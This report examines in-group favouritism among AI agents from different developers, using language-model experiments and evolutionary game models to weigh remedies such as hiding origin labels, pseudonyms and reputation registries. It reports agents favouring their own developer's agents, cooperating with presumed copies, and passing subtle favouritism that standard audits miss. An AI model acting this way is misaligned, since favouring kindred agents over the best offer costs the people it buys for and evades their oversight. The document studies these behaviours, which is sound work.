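Chen hid the candidates' labels in these tests, so agents had to work out who belonged to which group from the names in their logs. Showing the labels moved the mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favouring the generous outsider by 1.62 points to favouring the stingy insider by about half a point. A record of generosity can outweigh group membership, but on some models only when the labels are hidden.

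GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can treat groups evenly in one test and favour its own in another. When the societies formed on their own, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but with a polarised script it favoured its group by 5.61 points. The figure was 4.96 when the script showed only other agents' favouritism, and 0.23 when it showed only Astra's own supposed past choices. In the unscripted societies, Astra agents opened with even splits and then copied one another, so they saw even treatment. If Astra joined a market where other companies' agents already favoured their own, it might start doing the same.

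Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra, but Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders and largely did not copy its favouritism. The Claude tests were smaller, with eight societies per condition, so this is a single promising result and not yet evidence of how well Opus 5.5's behaviour would hold up in trade.

Real markets have no script, so something else must start the favouritism. Labels can, since most models had at least a small preference for their own label before they had any history. Wrapper defaults could too. If a list of sellers puts P's customers first, for example, the early records will show P's agents buying from one another. An agent that reads those records may mistake the effect of a commercial default for the way its group behaves, and keep buying from the group even after P has removed the list.

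### Hiding the labels too late

Whether hiding group labels ends favouritism depends on when the designer hides them. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) compared societies whose agents could see one another's group labels with societies whose agents never could. Each society had 20 agents, divided between two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon, and ran for 500 turns. In each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions, including a compliment, an offer of alliance and a criticism. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, and the agents saw their scores in later turns.

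Without labels, agents trusted both groups almost equally on all six models. With labels, they trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 on average. The gap was still widening when the runs ended. The models were all small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and agents lost nothing by giving a compliment, so Chen's results suggest that the labels may have had an unusually large effect here. Lee's design also can't separate the label's contribution to the final gap from that of experience, since the two built up together.

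Chen hid the labels after ten rounds in which everyone could see them, and most models went on favouring their own group. Lee's paper of May 2026 found no bias without labels, although Chen cites it as earlier work that interpreted favouritism without labels as a lasting group bias that standard audits miss. The audits in question count an agent's actions without checking who received them. In one pair of turns, for instance, an agent had a trust score of 0.50 for each of two partners, but it complimented the one from its own group and gave the other a neutral greeting. Neither message would look hostile to an auditor, and the agents did not become more critical or gossip more when labels appeared.

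The two sets of results are consistent because Lee's agents without labels never learned who belonged to which group, while Chen's had learned it before the labels were hidden and could remember it. To test whether memory explained the difference, Chen showed each agent the same two candidates under new names, while its log still used the old ones. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. It dropped by 5.9 points on GPT-4.1 and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. So the agents had been recognising individuals and recalling how those individuals and their groups behaved.

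When the labels stayed visible, new names made little difference, because an agent could still apply what it had learned about the group to any agent with that label. A marketplace that has shown origin labels for a year can't undo their effect just by deleting them from the headers, because the purchasing agent will remember that seller 4071 is one of P's. Giving every seller a new identifier would break that link, but it would also erase the seller's record of honest dealing, which is the evidence that led the stronger models to ignore the group.

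### Helping an agent that thinks alike

Expected similarity can lead agents to favour each other even if they have no history together and no attachment to a label. The argument for refusing in the donation game depends on the other agent's choice being fixed. But if two agents run on the same model and face the same decision, they will probably either both help or both refuse, and both do better if they help.

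Philosophers disagree about whether similarity is a good reason to help another agent. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it, so the agent's own choice counts as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. An agent's refusal doesn't cause its copy to refuse, so on this view the agent should refuse to help even an exact copy of itself.

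Language models are divided too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. They gave no model names and asked each agent to maximise its own points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always refused to cooperate.

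Six of the nine models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. All six refused at 0%, and each began to cooperate fully at some level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused at every level, even 100%, which is what causal decision theory recommends. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, then less as similarity rose further, and not at all at 100%.

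The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. It often included the argument that a similar agent would reach the same conclusion, and seldom mentioned the two agents' combined benefit. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected to share reasoning rather than on whether they shared a model. An origin label could still trigger such cooperation, because an agent might take a shared developer as a sign that the other agent will reason as it does.

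It's less clear that the models understood what makes a similarity score informative. In one version, the score came from coin tosses or dice rolls that an outside process made for each agent, so it contained no information about either agent. Of the five models in that test, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly discounted the score. When it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the meaningless score much as they did to other scores. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available.

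These models may treat similarity partly as another group label. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) deliberately uses it this way, dividing agents into in-group and out-group by how closely their personas match. A seller could exploit this by claiming to be 95% similar to every buyer.

But expected similarity doesn't explain all favouritism. It gives an agent a selfish reason to help only if the other agent's choice can affect it. When Claude Opus 4.8 shared its test capacity and purchasing budget, the recipient had nothing to offer in return. Opus might have reasoned about what it would want if the roles were reversed, but that involves more than predicting another agent's move.

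### How similar is similar enough?

Kundu and colleagues express the models' reasoning as an equilibrium to calculate when similarity is high enough. Suppose each agent believes that if it changes its choice, the other will make the same change with probability s and otherwise carry on as before. A shared strategy is stable if, given this belief, neither agent expects to gain by departing from it. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when s is 0, because each agent takes the other's choice as given, while at s = 1 the agents treat each other as exact copies.

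Take two agents in the donation game that both help, so that each gets b − c. If one of them considers refusing, there is a probability s that the other will refuse as well, leaving both with 0. There is a probability 1 − s that the other will still help, in which case the refuser gets b. Refusing is therefore worth (1 − s)b, and helping is stable if

b − c ≥ (1 − s)b, which simplifies to s ≥ c/b.

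If two agents both refuse, each gets 0. An agent that switches to helping loses c for certain and gains b only if the other also switches, so its expected gain is sb − c. Neither has a reason to switch if s is below c/b. Mutual help is therefore the only stable outcome when s is above c/b, and mutual refusal is the only one when s is below it. When s is exactly c/b, switching doesn't change an agent's expected gain.

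In the repeated game, the chance of a future meeting, w, has the same threshold, but for a different reason. There, an agent helps because the other could punish a refusal later, whereas an agent relying on similarity helps because it would take its own refusal as a sign that the other is refusing too.

The formula fits some of the models' behaviour well. The standard payoffs in the experiment correspond to a donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, plus one point for each player, so the threshold is 50%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from refusal to cooperation at about 50% similarity. Raising b to 5 and then 10 lowers the threshold to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

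This could produce favouritism. Suppose helping takes 2 points from an agent and gives its partner 5, so c/b = 0.4. Two agents from the same developer have a similarity of 0.8, and two from different developers have a similarity of 0.3. If both agents help, each gets 3 points. An agent that refuses to help a partner from its own developer can expect 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so it does better by helping. If the partner comes from another developer, refusing gives it an expected 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, so it does better by refusing. Self-interested agents would therefore cooperate only with agents from their own developer, which an observer would see as the ethnocentric strategy even though no agent cares who made another.

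Hiding origin in this market could raise or lower earnings, depending on how many developers there are. An agent that can't tell who made its partner has to use the average similarity. With four developers of equal size and random pairing, that average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. This is just above the 0.4 threshold for helping, so every agent helps, and average earnings rise from the 0.75 points a meeting that agents earned when they could recognise partners from their own developer to 3. With ten developers, the average similarity is 0.35, so no agent helps, and average earnings fall from 0.3 points a meeting to zero.

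More generally, an agent in this example helps strangers only if its own developer supplies more than a fifth of the agents. If one company supplies half the agents and five others supply a tenth each, the large company's agents will help everyone and the small companies' agents will help no one. Hiding origin would then let the small companies' agents receive help without giving any.

The cross-developer figure of 0.3 is an assumption and may be too low. When Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to questions about moral choices, personality and decision theory, similarity scores were all between 62% and 99%. At those levels, agents in the example would also help across developers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the models agreed much less, and they almost always refused to cooperate when shown the resulting scores. When they judged similarity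 by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same questions, they rated it much higher and cooperated more.

None of these scores measures s directly. Two models can give the same answers to a personality test and still act differently when one of them can profit from the other's trust. The best measure would be how often two agents make the same choice in the game, with the same payoffs. The argument also applies only to agents that treat their choices as evidence about others. GPT-5.4 mini would refuse everyone in the example, with or without labels.

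This case is also hard to classify. A careful buyer with no tie to any developer might be equally similar to every seller, and so have no reason to prefer one. But P's agent may correctly predict that another P-built agent is more likely to match its help. Its preference would then be based on expected conduct, which can justify treating sellers differently. If it assumes the similarity only because both agents have P in their headers, its preference is closer to favouritism.

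### Matching the remedy to the cause

If an agent reacts to the label itself, the natural remedy is to hide the label from the first meeting onward. Swapping labels when the log contains no past dealings would show whether the label is the cause. Adding reassuring information beside the label may not be enough. When Soffer and colleagues told models that their peers were safety-aligned, the models' overall conformity changed, but they still treated the two groups differently. Giving the agent something to lose may help. A purchasing agent whose instructions count every dollar over the best available offer as a failure is closer to the agents in Chen's tests that could keep points, though the results for Opus 4.8 show that having something to lose won't always be enough.

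To test whether favouritism is learned from past conduct, a company could give one copy of its agent the market's real log and another copy a log of even-handed dealing, then compare how the two treat the same sellers. If the real log leads to more favouritism, the remedy has to change what agents see one another do. A new marketplace could assign trading partners at random for the first few weeks, so that its early records show agents from different developers dealing fairly. A few good deeds probably won't repair a bad start. In Chen's experiments, when one group member won a prize and shared it, agents running on 13 of the 15 models barely changed how they treated the rest of the group. Chen concludes that a single act affects an individual's reputation, while a norm comes from repeated behaviour.

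Individual records are the other remedy for learned favouritism, which is why a reputation registry is worth considering. The stronger models already give more weight to an outsider's record of generosity than to group membership. Smaller models may also need the label removed, because they could otherwise read an outsider's good record and still choose the agent from their own group.

If favouritism comes from expected similarity, designers need to change what helping is worth to the agent. They could lower c, the points an agent gives up by helping, for instance by making warnings easy to send in a common format. They could also make repeated meetings more likely or penalise refusals. In the example, helping an agent from another developer is worth 0.3 × 5 − 2 = −0.5 points compared with refusing, so a penalty of just over half a point for each refusal would make helping worthwhile. If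 the enforcement body catches only half of the refusals, the penalty has to be just over one point. Agents like GPT-5.4 mini, which give no weight to similarity, would need an expected penalty of more than 2 points, the full value of c.

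## When does cooperation with everyone win in evolutionary models?

Universal cooperation wins in evolutionary models when agents can't easily and reliably recognise near-copies of themselves, and something other than the group marker ensures that helping benefits the helper. If recognition fails but helpers gain no such benefit, most agents end up helping nobody. These models are used to study which behaviour spreads once successful agents multiply, whereas experiments on language models record how agents behave now.

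### One cycle of the Hammond and Axelrod model

The best-known model comes from Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, who published *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* in 2006. Its world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so every cell has four neighbours. Each cell holds at most one agent. An agent carries one of four tags, which its neighbours can see, and follows two fixed rules, one for neighbours with its own tag and one for all others. Each rule is either to help or to refuse, which gives four strategies:

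| Strategy | Towards its own tag | Towards other tags | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Helps | Refuses | 75% |
| Universal cooperation | Helps | Helps | 15% |
| Selfish | Refuses | Refuses | 8% |
| Traitorous | Refuses | Helps | 2% |

The grid starts empty. At the start of each cycle, one agent with a random tag and random rules arrives in a random empty cell. Every agent's chance of reproducing then resets to 0.12, and each agent plays one round of the donation game with each of its neighbours. Helping lowers the helper's chance of reproducing by 0.01 and raises the neighbour's by 0.03. Next, the agents try to reproduce, one at a time in random order. An agent that succeeds places an offspring in an adjacent empty cell, if there is one. The offspring inherits the tag and both rules, but each trait has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance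 of dying.

The shares in the table are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 cycles. They changed little when Hammond and Axelrod doubled or halved the size of the grid, the number of tags or the amount by which helping lowers an agent's chance of reproducing. Agents in the model don't learn, remember each other or have feelings about other groups. The ethnocentric strategy spreads only because agents that follow it reproduce more.

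### What happens where two groups meet

Copies land next to their parents, so the grid fills with patches of agents that share a tag. Suppose an ethnocentric agent with a red tag, at the edge of its patch, meets a universal cooperator with a blue tag. The blue agent helps and the red agent refuses. The red agent's chance of reproducing rises from 0.12 to 0.15, and the blue agent's falls to 0.11. If neither could see tags and both cooperated, each would have a 0.14 chance.

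Each agent also has three other neighbours. If all three belong to its own patch and exchange help with it, each adds 0.02. Red then has 0.21 and blue has 0.17, so red is almost a quarter more likely to fill the next empty cell on the border. Without tags, both would have 0.20.

That last figure depends on the red agent helping when it can't see tags. It could instead refuse everyone and gain just as much from this one meeting. Hiding the tag stops the agent from treating the two groups differently, but gives it no reason to help both.

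Inside a patch, ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators behave identically, so neither has an advantage while the grid is still fairly empty. In 50 runs of the model, universal cooperators had a clear early lead in 16, ethnocentric agents did in another 16, and the remaining 18 were close. Ethnocentric agents won all 50, pulling ahead on average at around cycle 300, when the grid had filled up and the patches had run into one another. When the first 20 arrivals were all universal cooperators, their strategy did better early on but still lost.

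A fair start may therefore not be enough to keep a marketplace fair. Language-model agents might do better than the evolutionary model's agents, because they copy the conduct around them, which would be fair at first. But if ethnocentric agents earn more at the boundaries, firms will have a reason to switch to them however the market began.

Universal cooperators could be losing for either of two reasons. They might be bad at resisting selfish agents, which accept help from anyone and never return it, or ethnocentric agents might be exploiting them directly. Runs with fewer strategies separate the two explanations:

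| Strategies allowed | Universal cooperators | Ethnocentric agents | Selfish agents | Traitorous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 229 | 1,183 | 123 | 47 |
| Universal and selfish | 1,517 | – | 143 | – |
| Ethnocentric and selfish | – | 1,414 | 157 | – |
| Universal and ethnocentric | 257 | 1,369 | – | – |

Universal cooperators dominate selfish agents about as thoroughly as ethnocentric agents do. Selfish agents reproduce less because their copies settle next to them and refuse to help. An agent deep inside a selfish patch has a 0.12 chance of reproducing, compared with 0.20 for one deep inside a helpful patch. Universal cooperators do badly only when ethnocentric agents are present, which suggests that ethnocentric agents exploit them directly.

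This suggests screening agents for favouritism before they enter a marketplace. A platform could swap the origin labels on otherwise identical offers and turn away any agent whose choices follow the label. In the model, the excluded strategy never returns because the runs also block mutations that would recreate it. A real platform would have to repeat the test after every update to an agent, since the update could reintroduce favouritism.

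### The tag as a sign of a near-copy

The tag works so well because it happens to identify relatives. Two agents are relatives if they descend from the same arrival, so they usually follow the same rules. Neighbours with the same tag are relatives 89% of the time, and neighbours that are relatives have the same tag 95% of the time. An ethnocentric agent therefore avoids wasting help on most unrelated neighbours and rarely refuses a relative by mistake.

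Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, give a rule for when helping benefits a strain (a set of identical agents). If the benefit of help, b, is k times its cost, c, at least one in every k recipients must belong to the strain, so the strain's share of the help must be at least c/b. The same threshold applies to agents that expect a similar partner to match their choice, but the rule here doesn't depend on any such expectation. Helping benefits the strain because its members gain more from the help than the helpers lose.

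In the Hammond and Axelrod model, each act of help takes 0.01 from the helper and gives 0.03 to the recipient, so c/b is one third. About 75% of meetings are between relatives. If we treat relatives as copies, an agent that helps everyone is well above the one-third threshold. Each act gives relatives an average of 0.75 × 0.03 = 0.0225, for a net gain of 0.0125. An ethnocentric agent directs 89% of its help to relatives, which raises the net gain per act to about 0.0167.

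If this explanation is right, making tags less informative should hurt the ethnocentric strategy, and it does. Universal cooperators overtake ethnocentric agents when tags mutate 30% of the time while the rules keep their usual mutation rate. They also take over if tags stay accurate but ethnocentric agents mistake in-group members for outsiders half the time. When some agents can recognise actual relatives, which is a more accurate marker than the tag, those that help only relatives make up 76% of the population, and ethnocentric agents fall to 16%.

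Universal cooperation can also win when reading the tag takes too much effort. *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism* (Kaznatcheev, 2010) represents this effort by lowering the starting chance of reproducing for agents that treat the two groups differently. In this version, agents started with a 0.1 chance of reproducing, and helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance by 0.01 and raised the neighbour's by 0.025. Universal cooperation became the more successful strategy once the reduction for telling groups apart reached 0.004 to 0.0045, less than half the reduction for helping one neighbour.

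But overall cooperation fell slightly, from about 95.5% of decisions when ethnocentric agents dominated to 91.5% when universal cooperators did. Selfish agents were roughly five times as successful in the second case, and the help they withheld outweighed the extra help between groups. A designer who removes the advantage of favouritism may therefore get fairer treatment but slightly less cooperation overall.

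Language-model agents have shown a similar pattern in one small experiment. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) placed eight agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they could hunt together, share food, rob one another and have offspring. The researchers prompted two agents to care about everyone, two about those who returned their concern, two about their family and two only about themselves. Offspring inherited these dispositions.

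At least one agent that cared about everyone was still alive at step 80 in four of eight runs when agents could see one another's dispositions, and in all four runs when dispositions were hidden. Agents that helped only reciprocators sometimes mistook a cooperative partner for a selfish one and lost a potential ally. Agents that helped everyone avoided this mistake because they didn't have to judge their partners.

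The experiment only weakly supports hiding origin. Universal helpers survived in eight of the 12 runs, including all four in which dispositions were hidden. If hiding dispositions made no difference, those four runs would all be among the eight about 14% of the time. The hidden information also differed from origin. Zhou and colleagues hid how each agent was inclined to behave, which is much more useful to a partner than the name of the agent's developer, and agents could still see who their parents and offspring were.

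### Hiding tags when copies don't meet

Without tags, an agent in the Hammond and Axelrod model can only help everyone or refuse everyone. On the grid, about 80% end up helping. If agents instead meet random partners from the whole population, 12% end up helping when each agent has one meeting per cycle, and 3.4% when each has four.

Restoring the tags doesn't make cooperation common under random mixing. With four tags and one meeting per cycle, 61% of agents refuse everyone and 23% follow the ethnocentric strategy. With four meetings per cycle, the share that refuses everyone rises to 86%. The ethnocentric strategy still beats universal cooperation, but mainly because it helps fewer agents.

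Kaznatcheev and Shultz confirmed the grid's role by keeping interactions between neighbours but scattering offspring across the world. Cooperation then failed to develop, with or without tags. When offspring stayed close to their parents, cooperation developed both with and without tags, and tags mattered only later, after the patches had collided. Cooperation was over 40 percentage points higher with tags than without when the benefit was twice the cost, but under 10 points higher when the benefit was four times the cost.

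Bausch (2015) reports the opposite result in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, where more cooperation evolves when groups are dropped from the model. The two findings may rest on different assumptions about where agents live and whom they meet. Cooperation can start without tags, and it can do well without them when copies live close together.

Hiding tags therefore helps only where something else sustains cooperation. On the grid, cooperation is sustained because agents have copies of themselves as neighbours. A purchasing agent that picks sellers from a large directory has no such neighbours, and its market is more like random mixing. If the designers of such a market hide origin and change nothing else, the models predict that agents will stop discriminating and gradually stop helping as well.

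Even on the grid, the effect occurs only with a fairly small neighbourhood. Ethnocentric agents do best with six neighbours, and with 16 they only tie with agents that refuse everyone. A niche market where the same few agents trade every week might be small enough. A public marketplace with thousands of sellers would need other support, such as repeated dealings, shared records of conduct or penalties for refusing.

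Language-model agents start out more cooperative than the random arrivals in the evolutionary model. In the experiments by Cassel and colleagues, for example, most language models readily shared test capacity with other developers' models. This is compatible with the evolutionary models, but it is unclear whether the generosity would last if firms kept replacing their agents with whichever ones earned the most.

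The task itself can sustain cooperation. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather shovel alone than stay there. Two buyers' agents face a similar choice if both need a seller to correct a faulty listing. Suppose the correction is worth 3 points to each, and reporting the fault takes 1 point of effort, which they split if both report it. If one agent refuses, the other gets 2 points by reporting alone and 0 by refusing too, so it no longer loses by cooperating. It would still do better if its partner did the work, because it would then get all 3 points.

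*Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025) studied this game on a grid where agents carried tags and copied the strategies of successful partners. Universal cooperators dominated when there were many tags, helping subtracted little from the helper's payoff, and uninhabitable cells were scattered or moderately clustered. These cells have no obvious counterpart in a market, but the result suggests that universal cooperation has better prospects on jobs that an agent would rather do alone than leave undone.

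### Remembering individuals instead of groups

An agent can also protect itself from exploitation by remembering who has helped it. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, added memory to the Hammond and Axelrod model. Some agents could base their choice on their last meeting with anyone who had the partner's tag. Others ignored tags and could base their choice on their last meeting with that particular partner. The researchers also gave every agent a fixed chance of moving to a random empty cell in each cycle.

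When nobody moved, 75% of agents tracked groups, and most of these helped their own group and refused to help others. When the chance of moving was above 2%, about 80% tracked individuals, and around 70% of those played tit for tat, copying what the partner did last time. Movement had broken up the patches, so an agent's neighbours were no longer reliably from its own group. Members of a group were also less likely to share a strategy, which made the group's past behaviour a worse guide to what any one member would do.

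Tit for tat doesn't cooperate with everyone, because it refuses partners that have refused to cooperate. But it ignores tags and treats others differently only because of their conduct, so it doesn't show favouritism under the definition used for AI agents.

When agents had more than a 10% chance of moving per cycle, the benefit of movement disappeared and most agents refused to cooperate. This is probably because agents that keep moving seldom meet the same partner twice, so their memory is of little use. De and colleagues also found that Americans in states with more newcomers expressed less ethnocentric attitudes on average, but states differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

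The closest design choice for AI agents is to give each one a pseudonym, a lasting identifier that links its actions without revealing its origin. A purchasing agent could then remember that seller 4071 delivered late without knowing who built that seller. The stronger models in Chen's experiments already favour a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group when they can see both records. In a market where two agents rarely meet twice, each would need access to what others had learned, which a shared reputation registry could provide.

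Contact between groups can also make cooperation broader, not merely conditional. For example, P's agents might be able to send warnings about faulty chairs either to a list that only they can read or to a public list that helps everyone. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) modelled this kind of choice in *The evolution of universal cooperation*. Each agent could give up 1 point to create either 2 points for its own group or 3 points shared by everyone, or it could give up nothing. It then met another agent and could give up points to help it. Agents used this help to reward those that had contributed in the way they preferred.

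If agents met only members of their own group in the second stage, those that contributed only to their group came to dominate. If they were equally likely to meet members of either group, and help was valuable enough, universal contributors won. But when help was worth only 2.5 times what the helper gave up, mixing the groups let free-riders take over, while closed groups could sustain cooperation among their own members. Opening a market to every developer could therefore reduce cooperation if agents have too little to offer those that behave well.

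The shift was similar but smaller in the same comparison with human participants, who were in two groups of four. The estimated probability of contributing to everyone rose from 52% when people met only their own group to 73% when they met both. When the groups mixed, but not when they stayed separate, people who contributed to everyone were more likely to receive help than those who contributed only to their own group.

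In further simulations, Gross and colleagues found that universal cooperation is harder to establish when a population is split into many small groups. Many companies build wrappers around the same base models, so AI agents that sort one another by wrapper company would form more and smaller groups than if they sorted by base model.

### What reproduces when the agents are products

AI agents don't have offspring. The closest equivalent is adoption: users and firms choose agents that seem to work well, and developers copy features from successful rivals. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, describe a standard way to model this kind of spread. An individual i compares its payoff, π_i, with the payoff π_j of a randomly chosen neighbour j, and switches to j's strategy with probability

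1 / (1 + e^(s(π_i − π_j))),

where s measures how strongly payoffs affect the decision.

Suppose a firm's agent earns 0.5 points a meeting, and the firm learns that another firm's agent earns 2. If s is 1, the firm has an 82% chance of switching. If s is 0.1, the chance is 54%, which may be more realistic for many buyers. An office manager who sees only that the chairs came in under budget doesn't know what a different agent would have paid. Firms also choose agents for their brand, price and fit with existing software, so a strategy that earns more could still spread slowly.

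Adoption also rewards only some kinds of favouritism. A warning about faulty chairs saves another P-built agent more than it costs the sender, so P's customers gain overall. But if a P-built purchasing agent overpays a P-built seller by $10 for a chair, one customer of P loses $10 and another gains $10. P's customers as a whole gain nothing, and they lose money if a rival offered the chair for less. The models therefore give much more reason to expect favouritism in sharing information, computing capacity and technical help than in prices.

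Where the models do apply, they may fit AI agents better than people. Two people with the same nationality or accent can behave very differently, so those markers are weak evidence of whether a stranger will return a favour. P's agents may share a base model, a system prompt and default settings, and P can release thousands of them in a day. The ethnocentric strategy succeeds because tags predict behaviour accurately, and a label that identified an agent's model, prompt and settings could do this at least as well as the tags on the grid.

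A label that names only the base model is less informative. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, favoured Claude as judge far more often inside the Claude Code wrapper than without it, so an agent that saw only "Opus" in a header could not predict which way it would behave. Customers who configure their own agents add further variation, much as mutation does in the evolutionary model.

Mixing components could weaken the link between label and behaviour still more. In *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, Mouri and Shultz (2015) gave each new agent two parents instead of copying a single agent, so it could inherit its tag from one parent and its rules from the other. Universal cooperators then dominated as long as helping cost less than about 40% of its benefit. They never dominated with copying, or when agents could mate only within their own group.

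The nearest equivalent in AI is a product that runs one developer's model inside another's wrapper. However, the evolutionary model gave universal cooperators an extra advantage. Two agents could mate only if at least one was willing to help the other, so universal cooperators could mate with any neighbour, while two ethnocentric agents with different tags could not mate. A company, by contrast, can combine components from two developers whether or not their agents help each other.

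Another difference is that a developer can change all its agents at once. On the grid, a new strategy starts with a single mutant or arrival and has to spread from there. P can change the strategy of its whole fleet in one update, and may judge the result by how the fleet does overall. Suppose P supplies 40% of the agents in a market where pairs form at random, helping costs 1 point and gives 3, and other developers' agents don't react to how P's agents treat them. P's choice then adds the following to its fleet's earnings per agent in each meeting:

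| P's agents help | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only P's agents | 0.4 × (3 − 1) | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 0.4 × 3 − 1 | 0.2 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |

When labels are visible, P does best if its agents favour each other. When labels are hidden, they can't do this, and helping everyone is better for P than helping no one. For a developer with 20% of the market, helping everyone changes the fleet's earnings by 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4 points, so it does better if its agents help no one. The break-even share is again c/b, or one third. As with agents that reason from similarity, hiding origin encourages a large developer's agents to help everyone and a small developer's agents to help no one.

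This changes if other agents do react. When they remember which agents refused them, or can look it up, P's agents can lose future help by turning outsiders away. Several of the design choices below depend on that kind of response:

| Condition that favours cooperation across groups | Matching design choice | What the transfer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies meet often and nobody can see tags | Hide origin labels | Something other than living next to copies, such as repeat business, keeps agents helping |
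| Tags often fail to identify copies | Let customers combine one developer's model with another's wrapper | Agents with the same label then behave differently, and other agents notice |
| Telling groups apart costs more than it gains | Withhold labels, so that agents have to infer origin | Inferring origin stays expensive, and the expense affects which agents firms adopt |
| No ethnocentric agents are present | Test agents with swapped labels before admitting them | Agents behave in the market as they did in the test |
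| Agents remember individuals and change partners now and then | Give each agent a lasting pseudonym | Agents meet again or can consult a shared record |
| Groups mix and agents reward those that help everyone | Open the market to all developers and pair agents across them | Agents can see who helped, and the rewards are large enough to keep out free-riders |
| Helping costs little compared with its benefit | Adopt common formats for warnings and orders | The saving applies equally to every developer's agents |

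## What happens when agents cannot see each other's origin?

In the experiments so far, agents mostly stop grouping by origin when designers remove every visible marker of it. However, the most capable models can often tell which company's model wrote a text, so removing the labels may not keep origin secret. Little evidence yet suggests that agents act on such guesses. Even when concealment works, it can deprive agents of useful information, and they may rely on worse clues instead.

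### What a designer has to hide

Origin can reach other agents in several ways, and a model name in a message header is only the most obvious. The chair market might need all of these changes:

| Where origin shows | Example | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent names and headers | A seller's agent appears as "Q-seller-12" | Give each agent a random pseudonym |
| System prompts | The purchasing agent's instructions list each seller's model | Delete the names from the instructions |
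| Provider fields | A quote carries a data field naming the model that wrote it | Strip the field before the quote arrives |
| Group names | All of Q's agents trade as "Team Teal" | Avoid any name that several agents share |
| Message formats | Only P's agents use P's compact order format | Require one format from everyone |
| Message text | A seller's agent mentions that Google trained it | Filter or rewrite the text |

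The orchestrator, the software that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents, can make most of these changes and keep the deleted information in its own records.

Agents can reveal origin in their messages by repeating what they know. In the 12-agent games run by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents that could see true family labels named a family in 32% to 62% of their messages, while agents without labels never did. If a designer removes family names from the headers but leaves them in one system prompt, the agent that reads it can pass the names on to the rest.

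Replacing company names with neutral ones doesn't help if agents from the same company share the new name. Factions formed around colours as well as family names, since a colour shared by all of one company's agents still shows which agents belong together. In the runs without labels, agents couldn't infer these groups from each other's identifying numbers, because the researchers shuffled the agents before numbering them.

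Suppose Q supplies the agents for 25 sellers, and one of those sellers sends broken chairs. If the purchasing agent knows that seller only by a pseudonym, such as seller 4071, it can avoid that one seller. If it instead knows the seller by a group name, such as Teal, it may avoid all 25 sellers who share the name.

Pseudonyms can accidentally reveal which agents belong to the same group. If Q registers its 25 agents on the same afternoon and the marketplace numbers them in order, sellers 4071 to 4095 will all be Q's, and a purchasing agent with a long memory may notice that they behave alike. Assigning the numbers at random avoids this problem.

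### Debates without names

One of the clearest tests of hiding sources is *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which studied debates between agents. Five agents running on the same model first answered a question separately. Each agent then saw its own answer and one peer's answer, and could revise its own. The standard prompt identified which answer was the agent's own, while the anonymised prompt labelled the answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

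When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to its peer's answer and how often it kept its own. The gap is the switching rate minus the keeping rate. The agents were copies with the same instructions, so neither answer should be better on average. If agents judge only the content, the gap should therefore be near zero.

The study models each agent as having a certain strength of belief in each answer, to which it adds a weight for whoever gave that answer. Call the beliefs a(own) and a(peer), the weights w(own) and w(peer), and the total of all beliefs and weights T. Then

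gap = [(a(peer) − a(own)) + (w(peer) − w(own))] / T.

The first difference comes from what the agent believes about the answers, and the second comes only from their source. Suppose an agent considers only two answers, its own, which it believes with strength 3, and its peer's, which it believes with strength 2. If it gives both sources a weight of 2, T is 9, and it keeps its answer with probability 5/9. If it gives itself a weight of 1 and its peer a weight of 3, that probability falls to 4/9, although neither argument has changed. Hiding the sources should make the weights equal.

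The experiment covered five open-weight models and four sets of questions. These are the gaps for questions from professional medicine and school mathematics, where a positive number means that agents leaned towards the peer:

| Model | Medicine, sources shown | Medicine, sources hidden | Maths, sources shown | Maths, sources hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
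| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |
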